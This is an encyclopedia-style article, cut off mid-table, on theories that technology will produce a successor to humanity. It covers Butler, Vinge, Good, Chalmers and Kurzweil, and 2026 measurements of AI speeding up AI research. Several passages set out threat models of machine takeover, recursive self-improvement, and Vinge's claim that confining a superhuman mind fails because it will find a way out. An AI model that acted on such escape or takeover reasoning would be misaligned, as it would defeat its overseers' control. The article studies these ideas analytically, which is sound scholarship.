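# Evolutionary-gap theories of human-machine transition and the Singularity

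## The shared claim and its terms

Evolutionary-gap theories of human-machine transition describe a long-term future in which technology leads from humans to a successor, whatever kind of being follows them as the leading intelligent life on Earth. Engineers, philosophers, biologists and a science-fiction novelist have proposed such theories, but they disagree about what the successor will be and whether anyone should welcome it. The best-known versions predict the Singularity, a period in which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and transforms human life.

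The theories share an argument in three steps. Natural selection produced human beings slowly, over millions of years. Technology now changes much faster than human genes can. If this continues, the leading intelligent life on Earth will at some point no longer be human.

Biologists accept the first step. The second is true as a statement about speed, but the situation it describes is old. Pievani (2021), in *Human techno-evolution and the future*, points out that stone tools from the Lomekwi 3 site in Kenya are 3.3 million years old. Technology has therefore surrounded human infants and their ancestors for far longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. That long history has so far produced humans, so the third step does not follow from the first two. It needs a further premise about what is different now, and the theories differ mainly in what that premise is.

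The phrase "evolutionary gap" comes from the subtitle of Joseph Carvalko's 2012 book, *The Techno-Human Shell: A Jump in the Evolutionary Gap*. Danaylov (2013), in *Joseph Carvalko on the Techno-Human Shell*, introduces Carvalko as a lawyer, engineer and inventor with ten patents. The phrase is not an established scientific term. When biologists write of a gap, they often mean the one between humans and other apes, and some argue that gradual evolution bridges it. *Can Chimpanzee Biology Highlight Human Origin and Evolution?* extends this argument to language and symbolism, which it treats as the last apparent gap between humans and chimpanzees. Carvalko uses the phrase for a gap in our future, and applied to the other theories it means the distance between the humans that natural selection produced and the successor that technology may produce.

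### Three possible successors

The successor might be an altered human, a separate machine, or a compound of human and machine that functions as one being.

Carvalko expects humans to be altered by computers inside their bodies. In the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of his book *The Techno-Human Shell*, engineers fuse biology and digital technology into a whole that "future generations will deem their anatomy", which blurs the distinction between an altered human and a human-machine compound. Writers on the subject often call a person transhuman if technology has altered them but they still belong to human society, and call a being posthuman if it descends from humans through technical change but is no longer human. The narrator of Carvalko's short story *Crossing the Evolutionary Gap* (2017), published in Technology and Society, is born unaltered, counts as transhuman by 2056 and becomes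 posthuman around 2115.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so the successor he describes is a compound of the two. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg also have a compound in mind, in which humans and artificial intelligence (AI) become a single unit for natural selection to act on. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicts separate machines and regards them as humanity's children. The computer scientist Richard Sutton likewise sees AI as humanity's descendant and heir. The psychologist Susan Blackmore belongs with Moravec and Sutton, since she argues that machines are starting to copy, vary and select information for themselves. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge leaves open whether the successor will be a compound or a separate machine, because he thought superhuman minds could arise either in computers or from the enhancement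 of human brains. The philosopher David Roden also leaves this open, and asks at what point any such being would have stopped being part of humanity.

### Natural selection, replicators and species

Whether these transitions count as evolution depends on what evolution requires. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave an influential answer in 1970 and reworded it in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out both versions. In the 1978 version, evolution by natural selection requires three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction).

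One of Darwin's examples was a population of wolves in which long-legged wolves run faster and catch more prey. Suppose that ten wolves in a hundred have long legs, that leg length passes unchanged from one parent to its offspring, and that long-legged wolves leave 1.2 offspring for every one left by short-legged wolves. In the next generation, the ratio of long-legged to short-legged wolves is 12 to 90, so just under 12 per cent have long legs. The ratio is multiplied by 1.2 again in each later generation, and the long-legged share reaches about 41 per cent after ten generations and 81 per cent after twenty. If leg length were not inherited, the share would stay at 10 per cent however well the long-legged wolves hunted.

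Twenty human generations take about five hundred years, and a one-fifth advantage in offspring is very large for people. But a manufacturer can change every unit of next year's model. The second step of the shared claim is based on this difference in speed.

Lewontin's conditions do not refer to genes, so scholars have applied them to immune cells, ideas and much else. The conditions are also less exact than they look. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that a population can evolve even if all its variants leave the same average number of offspring, as long as one variant breeds twice as fast. A population at a stable balance can also meet all three conditions without evolving. Showing that machines vary, inherit and reproduce unequally makes natural selection a reasonable description of them, but does not show what selection will produce.

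In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins instead took as his basic unit the replicator, which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Genes are the standard case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins gave replicators three properties: they last a long time in the form of their copies, they multiply, and their copies are accurate. A replicator may need help to be copied, as a gene needs elaborate molecular machinery and a printed page needs a photocopier.

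Dawkins thought that genes might not be the only replicators, and he coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a technique, that spreads by imitation. Researchers have largely abandoned memetics, the research programme that grew out of this idea. Dawkins himself admitted that memes seem to change in transmission much more often than genes do, and critics complained that memes have no clear boundaries. Some insights from memetics survive in dual-inheritance theory, which studies how genes and culture evolve together.

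A more basic doubt is whether evolution needs replicators at all. Selection can work wherever offspring tend to resemble their parents, and faithful copying is only one form of resemblance. This counts against a theory that says evolution cannot happen without replicators. But it makes the general idea of machine evolution easier to defend, since machines could evolve even if nobody ever identified their equivalent of a gene.

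Species membership seems a natural test of the shared claim's third step, in which the successor leaves humanity behind, but the most familiar definition of a species gives no useful result for robots. Under that definition, the Biological Species Concept, members of a species can interbreed and have fertile offspring with one another but not with outsiders. A woman with a computer in her skull is therefore human as long as she could have fertile children with an unaltered man. Changes to inherited genes might eventually create a new species, but implants alone would not. The test fails for robots because they do not interbreed. It has the same problem with bacteria and other asexual organisms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* notes, and biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species.

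Another definition of species does not support the claim either. The philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a lineage, so belonging to *Homo sapiens* depends on ancestry and no trait is essential to it, not even reason. On his view, a child born into the human lineage is human whatever its peculiarities, while a robot that thought exactly like a person would not be. Boundaries between species are also vague, since new species usually form gradually. A theorist who says that the successor will "no longer be human" must therefore mean more than a taxonomist would, and has to explain what.

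### Samuel Butler and the early history

The idea of evolving machines is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces it through fiction and scientific speculation from the 1860s to the 1950s, in a history that begins in earnest with the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler spent five years in New Zealand, where he read *The Origin of Species* soon after arriving in 1859. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the name Cellarius. The text is in Project Gutenberg's *Canterbury Pieces*.

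Butler began by observing that machinery had advanced from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* much faster than animals and plants had progressed. He asked what would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and replied that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Usefulness to people, he wrote, plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among living things. Small watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. A footnote gives an example of a vestigial organ, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad flat base that kept the heat off the table. Butler thought such relics rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts more promptly than natural selection. Although the pipe example is a joke, it already contains the second step of the modern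 claim.

Butler expected machines to domesticate people. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would live comfortably enough, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. That dependence would last until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which Butler thought was a remote prospect, though people were doing their best to bring it about. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

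Two years later Butler argued the reverse. In "Lucubratio Ebria", a second article for *The Press* that is also in the Project Gutenberg collection, he rebuked "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, for treating machines as creatures that will triumph over mankind. He now held that machines are extra limbs. In his account, the ape that learned to carry a stick added to its own body, and its descendant is a "vertebrate machinate mammal" who keeps part of his memory in a pocket-book. Natural selection preserves the new limbs, and they change the people who grow up among them, so that we are shaped by the plough and the printing press as well as by our parents. Butler concluded that the rich, who can command more limbs, are more highly organised beings than the poor. This half-serious conclusion anticipates later arguments about unequal access to enhancement.

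Butler used both lines of thought in "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Taylor and Dorin show how he answered the obvious objection that no machine gives birth to another of its kind. He treated reproduction as collective, arguing that other machines help make nearly every machine, just as bees help flowers reproduce. He also described humans and machines as evolving together, driven by commerce, because people profit from better machines and so keep breeding them. This time he feared that machines might live on their makers as parasites, and that by evening out differences in human strength they might weaken selection on the body until it degenerated.

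Butler was the first writer to predict a takeover by evolving machines, but how much of this he believed is uncertain. Some reviewers thought the chapters were meant to make Darwin look absurd. Butler denied this in the *Preface to Second Edition* (Standard Ebooks), where he professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin and called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he declined to name. He took the idea of machines as limbs more seriously, recalling in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* (Standard Ebooks) that it had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he thought "quite sound".

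Others arrived at similar ideas within a few years. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, presented a paper to a Cambridge debating club describing a machine of wheels and bands that could learn from experience and might "make others like itself". Its descendants would vary slightly, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest. Marshall's account applies Darwin much more strictly than Butler's, since it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions and needs no human breeder. It had almost no influence because the paper stayed unpublished until 1994.

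Taylor and Dorin find that fear of takeover is the most prominent theme in the writing up to the 1950s. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines design better machines in rapid succession until only the last of them survives, and the final humans take comfort in the thought that evolution will go on. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about human dependence. Its characters live underground, physically feeble, inside a machine that supplies all their needs and then breaks down. The physicist J. D. Bernal was the boldest advocate of co-evolution. In 1929 he called normal man "an evolutionary dead end", expected people to replace their body parts with synthetic ones, and thought humanity might split into one race that took the technological path and another that stayed with nature.

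Today's main positions on takeover, co-evolution and dependence therefore predate the electronic computer, so they cannot have been inferred from the recent record of computing, even if it now supports them. Their age does not make them right, and the selection of works is narrow. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and they acknowledge a possible dystopian bias in the works, which were written mostly by young white men. Only one work in the survey, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", deals at any length with whether humans could control the machines' reproduction.

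### Three senses of "Singularity"

The word "Singularity" came into this discussion later, and writers use it for at least three different claims:

- A limit on prediction: once minds greater than ours exist, we cannot foresee what they will do (Vinge).
- An intelligence explosion: intelligent machines design better machines, which design better ones still (the mathematician I. J. Good).
- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself and so advances exponentially, along curves regular enough to forecast from (Kurzweil).

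Eliezer Yudkowsky drew this distinction in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He observed that the three claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's curves to 2099 is predicting a world that nobody can predict if the strong form of Vinge's claim is true. They are also assuming that progress will stay on its old curve after smarter minds take charge of it, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion. The term was still ambiguous in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the Singularity had arrived. He described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is close to Kurzweil's sense of the word and far from Vinge's.

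## Vernor Vinge's Singularity: minds beyond human understanding

Vinge gave his theory its best-known form in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the text of that talk, predicts a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". Its cause would be the creation of minds more intelligent than ours, which Vinge thought could happen in four ways:

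- Computers might "wake up" and become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might do so together with their users.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

All but the biological route depend on better hardware. Computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and on the strength of that trend Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years already, so he committed himself to dates and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. (Kurzweil later settled on 2045.)

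Predicting a date from hardware trends requires knowing how much hardware is enough, and in 1993 nobody knew. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines could have been short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion.

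Vinge thought it would probably be easier to enhance people than to build a mind from scratch, because in humans the hardest problems are already solved. He called this approach intelligence amplification, and his examples included chess teams that pair a person with a program. It would also let humans become their own successors, which he considered the best outcome anyone could ask for. But he was not convinced it would be safer. Enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and humans have competitive instincts that evolved over millions of years, so a creature designed from scratch might be kinder.

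### Thinking as a substitute for natural selection

Vinge expected sudden change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator". Natural selection can test thicker fur in a colder climate only on hares that are born with it, which then survive or die. A person who wants a warmer coat can imagine several and reject the bad ones without sewing any. Vinge estimated that this ability lets humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would, he argued, leave us as far behind as we have left the other animals.

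The analogy explains how the pace of change could jump while the laws of nature and the available materials stayed the same, but it is a poorer guide to the size of the next jump. An imagined trial is only as good as the model of the world behind it, and people correct their models through experiments and prototypes, which faster thinking does not always speed up. The move from natural selection to thought also replaced one process with another, whereas a fast computer might only think as humans do, but faster.

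Vinge saw this last difficulty. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important case, since a dog's mind could run very fast for a thousand years without reaching any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, though he found it hard to say exactly how. His evolutionary analogy is about speed, so it supports weak superhumanity, but the comparison with the rise of humans needs the strong version.

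### Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction

Vinge's account of runaway growth in machine intelligence relied on I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects Good's idea to what AI companies now call recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI.

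Good described the ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not followed this idea through, because such a machine would not be a tool of humans, any more than humans are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Good also thought, wrongly, that someone would probably build one in the twentieth century.

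Good's argument also has a gap. By definition, the machine designs better than people do, but this does not prove that it can design something better than itself. If people could build this machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one, and the same reasoning applies to each machine after that. But each might be only slightly better than the last, and nothing in Good's argument stops the improvements from shrinking towards zero.

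The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, so that readers could examine its assumptions one at a time. He used "AI" for machine intelligence at the human level and "AI+" for anything above it. "AI++" stood for intelligence as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. In outline, he argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
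2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to these claims. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from doing what they otherwise could, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

Premise 2 depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers argued that they would need an "extendible" method, one they can readily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having a child reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust the method to produce a child twice as intelligent. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might have the same drawback if nobody understood why the brain works, although the copy could run faster. Training a program is more promising, because developers can change the program, the data or the amount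 of computing and try again. Companies already revise the recipe for one language model to make the next.

Premise 3 requires machines that can keep extending the method themselves. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers can build only a successor that is 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gains keep halving, the series levels off. Chalmers took this possibility seriously but thought people's choices were a more likely obstacle. He also allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive, so someone could accept his whole argument and still reject Vinge's dates.

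### The shrinking-interval calculation

A simple example shows what an explosion requires. Suppose that the first improvement takes two years and doubles the speed at which the machines work, and that every later improvement takes the same amount of work and doubles the speed again. The second improvement then takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total time in years is

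2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which gets ever closer to 4 without reaching it. After five improvements, three years and ten and a half months have passed. After ten, the total is about a day and a half short of four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky used these intervals in a 1996 essay to argue that a Singularity could follow quickly once machines matched human researchers.

More generally, if the first interval is *T* and each later one is *r* times as long as the one before, the whole series takes *T*/(1 − *r*), provided *r* is less than 1. In the example, *T* is 2 and *r* is one half.

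Everything depends on the assumption that each improvement takes the same amount of work. People tend to make the easy improvements first, and machines probably would too. If each improvement takes *h* times as much work as the last while the machines' speed still doubles, then *r* is *h*/2:

| Work needed, compared with the previous improvement | First four intervals, in years | Time for the whole series |
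|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | No limit |

If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the machines' extra speed, and they improve at a steady exponential rate. If each takes three times as much, progress slows even though the machines keep getting faster.

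Fixed delays also prevent the series from finishing in a finite time. Suppose building and testing equipment takes one month of every interval, and only the remaining 23 months of the first interval shrink. The intervals then approach one month instead of zero, and a hundred improvements take about twelve years. But the first ten still take less than five years and make the machines about a thousand times faster. Diminishing returns and delays can therefore rule out an explosion in the strict sense and still allow a very fast transition.

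### The "opaque wall"

Vinge's claim that the future would become unknowable, which does not follow from speed alone, came partly from his experience as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will do, and he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their unknowable futures millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning only the planets of our solar system seemed unknowable.

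Superhuman minds are hard to predict partly because people predict one another by imagining what they would do in the other person's place. This method fails for a mind much more capable than their own, because anyone who could work out all its decisions in advance would have to be about as intelligent as it is.

Vinge also expected the kind of individual mind we make predictions about to disappear. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or contract their self-awareness to suit a problem. He argued that our ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with only weak links between them. Roden later made the difficulty of understanding posthumans in advance central to his own theory.

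The claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because Vinge predicts much about superhuman minds. He says attempts to confine them will fail, since a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it will eventually find a way out. He expects competition to favour machines without built-in rules, and he thinks humanity might die out. Some predictions of this kind are reasonable, because one can often foresee the result of a process without foreseeing its steps. For example, someone who barely knows chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

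### Replies to Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson published a collection of replies to Vinge. Hanson's own reply disputed both the speed of progress Vinge predicted and the "wall" blocking our view of the future. He accepted that smarter designers work faster, but argued that their tasks also get harder as the easy gains run out. Average IQ scores had risen for most of a century without accelerating. Engineers had worked with better and better computers, yet chips had not improved at a faster rate. In the terms of the table above, Hanson thought the difficulty of the work had risen roughly as fast as the designers' ability to do it.

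The philosopher Max More questioned whether human-level AI would lead to anything smarter, observing that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not yet built anything smarter than themselves. He granted that millions of fast artificial minds would bring swift progress, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because they would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and deal with slower organisations.

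Other contributors discussed Vinge's idea that the Singularity is a wall we cannot see past. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if we could know nothing about life after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to influence it. He thought we could know something, because a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake. (His 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats that mistake as the central danger.) The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that physics and the theory of computation limit any mind, however intelligent. In 1982, for example, physicists showed, using only facts known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Hanson added that goldfish fail to understand us because, unlike people, they cannot think abstractly at all. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, as in fog, rather than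 stop at a wall.

Not all the contributors were critics. Yudkowsky, who later campaigned against building superintelligence, wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity.

The replies are stronger against Vinge's claim that the future beyond the Singularity is completely unknowable than against his claim that progress will accelerate. They show that he had no good reason for the first claim, although Nielsen conceded that nobody can forecast social and political institutions well even now. Hanson's case against acceleration is based on a period when humans were still doing the research, so it leaves open what will happen when machines do it.

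### A future without a Singularity

In the 1993 paper, Vinge also considered what would happen if the Singularity never came. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers had failed to automate the design work that further progress required. People would have very powerful computers that never "woke up". He thought this might look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

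In his 2007 Long Now Foundation talk "What If the Singularity Does Not Happen?", Vinge still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. For the sake of argument, he supposed that programmers never learn to write the necessary software. He sketched three possible futures. In one, great powers return to threatening each other with nuclear destruction. In another, a smaller human population prospers over a long period of slower progress. In the third, civilisation goes through repeated cycles of disaster and recovery. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

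### Evidence from AI research since 2025

In both texts the Singularity fails because people cannot automate the work of making better machines. AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how far AI can automate this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is about how much coding agents, AI systems that carry out long programming tasks, speed up the company's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in March 2026 the agents completed without help an estimated 23 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46 per cent. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

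Some of this rise may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement about what to investigate. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, at least in the sample they discussed, but said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

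These figures show machines doing part of the work, but Good's loop also requires that this work make AI improve faster. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, addresses that question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with models from other companies included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence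 METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated what a doubling would mean. The argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast.
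2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the figure must be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year.

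One observed speed-up cannot show that progress will keep accelerating. An explosion requires each interval to be shorter than the last, but a doubling in pace could also come from a single jump followed by steady progress at the new rate. Cotra's third step makes extrapolation harder, because it means that AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the present pace. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

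The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that forecasts of this kind rely too heavily on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that an extrapolation from benchmark scores implies that by September 2026 the best models could complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times the roughly twelve minutes he derives from OpenAI's internal data. The comparison shows how far results on tidy tasks can overstate what agents do in everyday work, but it does not refute METR's finding, because it concerns other companies and measures reliability instead of the pace of research.

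Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a similar gap widening between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Mathematics is among the easily checked tasks. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs in a formal language that a computer can verify. AI research includes both kinds of task. A program can score a new model on a benchmark but cannot easily assess whether a research question was worth asking. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

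They also argue that the pace of social transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. More raised a similar objection in 1998, and such delays play the same role as the fixed month in the calculation above. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, so their argument does not count against greater-than-human intelligence. If they are right, superhuman minds could exist for years before most of human life changed, whereas Vinge thought the posthuman era might begin within months or even days. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is improving itself but denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff.

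People could also choose to slow down, the kind of defeater Chalmers thought most likely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September 2026. That same weekend, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that fear would not be enough to halt progress, because advances bring such a great advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

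## Ray Kurzweil's Singularity: accelerating change and merger with machines

Kurzweil's Singularity results from a long acceleration and does not require a sudden breakthrough. He thinks technology has been speeding up since the first stone tools, as biological evolution did before it. He expects that by the middle of this century technology will change too fast for an unaided human brain to follow. He also expects people to merge with their machines along the way, so that humanity takes part in the Singularity.

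### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that any evolutionary process speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. DNA gave life a way to record successful designs, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the same law to both. He also describes a second feedback, in which people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the rate of growth itself rises.

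Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they assume progress will continue at today's pace. In 2001 he estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. This figure counts every decade at the pace it reaches by its end. Ten years at twice the pace of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, add up to 20,460. If the pace rises continuously instead, the total is about 14,800. Nobody can check the ten-year doubling directly because progress has no agreed unit.

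Kurzweil measured progress in computing by the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. He plotted this figure for 49 machines, starting with the equipment used in the 1890 US census. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to integrated circuits.

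This is his best evidence, and other data support the general trend. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. He thought chips might have improved more slowly in the last decade of that period, though better software and running many processors at once seemed to make up for it.

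### The equations

Kurzweil's mathematical model has three variables:

- *V* is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost.
- *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them.
- *t* is time.

He makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

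(The 2001 essay writes the second equation as an integral, *W* = *c*₂∫*V* d*t*, taken from time 0 to *t*. Read strictly, this leaves out the knowledge that existed at the start, without which nothing could grow.) Putting the first equation into the second gives

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so the solution is *W* = *W*₀ exp(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), where *W*₀ is the initial stock of knowledge and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Since *V* is proportional to *W*, it grows at the same rate. If *c*₁*c*₂ is 0.35 per year, for example, both double about every two years.

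To get growth faster than this, Kurzweil adds a fourth variable, *N*, for the amount people spend on computing. He assumes that *N* grows exponentially and that knowledge grows in proportion to *N* times *V*:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*NW*

The growth rate of knowledge is now *c*₁*c*₂*N*, which itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. Suppose computers double in power every two years at first, and spending doubles every ten. After a decade computers double in power every year, and after two decades every six months. Over thirty years, their power grows by a factor of about 33,000 if spending stays constant, and by more than a million billion if it doubles each decade.

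The formula printed in 2001 does not describe double exponential growth. The formula, *V* = *a*(*b*^(*ct*))^(*dt*), simplifies to *a* times *b* raised to the power *cdt*². This grows faster than an exponential, but its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of the fixed percentage that a double exponential requires. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's next book on the subject, restates the model as differential equations and derives a double exponential.

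Moravec thought the first assumption too cautious, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If a faster circuit and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they make it four times as fast. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) therefore tried *V* = exp(*W*), with knowledge *W* growing at the rate *V*. The solution is *V* = −1/*t*, where time *t* rises from negative values to zero. *V* is 1/8 eight years before zero, 1/4 four years before, and 1/2 two years before. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, as in the shrinking-interval calculation for the intelligence explosion, and *V* becomes infinite at zero. Moravec decided this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but found that weaker assumptions could also lead to infinity.

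The table compares these cases with one in which new ideas become harder to find.

| Assumption | Growth of computing power |
|---|---|
| Power is proportional to knowledge, and spending is constant | Exponential |
| Power is proportional to knowledge, and spending grows exponentially | Double exponential |
| Power per computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge | Infinite at a finite date |
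| Each addition to knowledge multiplies power | Infinite at a finite date |
| Power is proportional to knowledge, but twice as much knowledge makes the next addition cost twice as much computing | Linear |

Kurzweil rejects the infinite cases because matter and energy seem to be finite. In a published exchange, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he noted that the formulas easily produce infinity, and said that a subtle change in the assumptions makes the difference between the Singularity as a "wall" and as a "surge".

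This sensitivity is a weakness of the model because nobody can measure *W*, so we cannot tell from the data which assumption is right. The feedback loop also cannot explain the early part of Kurzweil's curve. The calculators of 1910 did very little to design their successors, yet computing power per dollar was already growing exponentially. People were doing the work, but Kurzweil's equations have no term for them, though Moravec did include a constant one. The equations may fit the century of data Kurzweil used less well than they would fit a future in which computers do most of the research.

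### Six epochs and a chart of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) claims that biology and technology form one accelerating sequence. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each using the information-processing methods of the previous one to create something new.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures |
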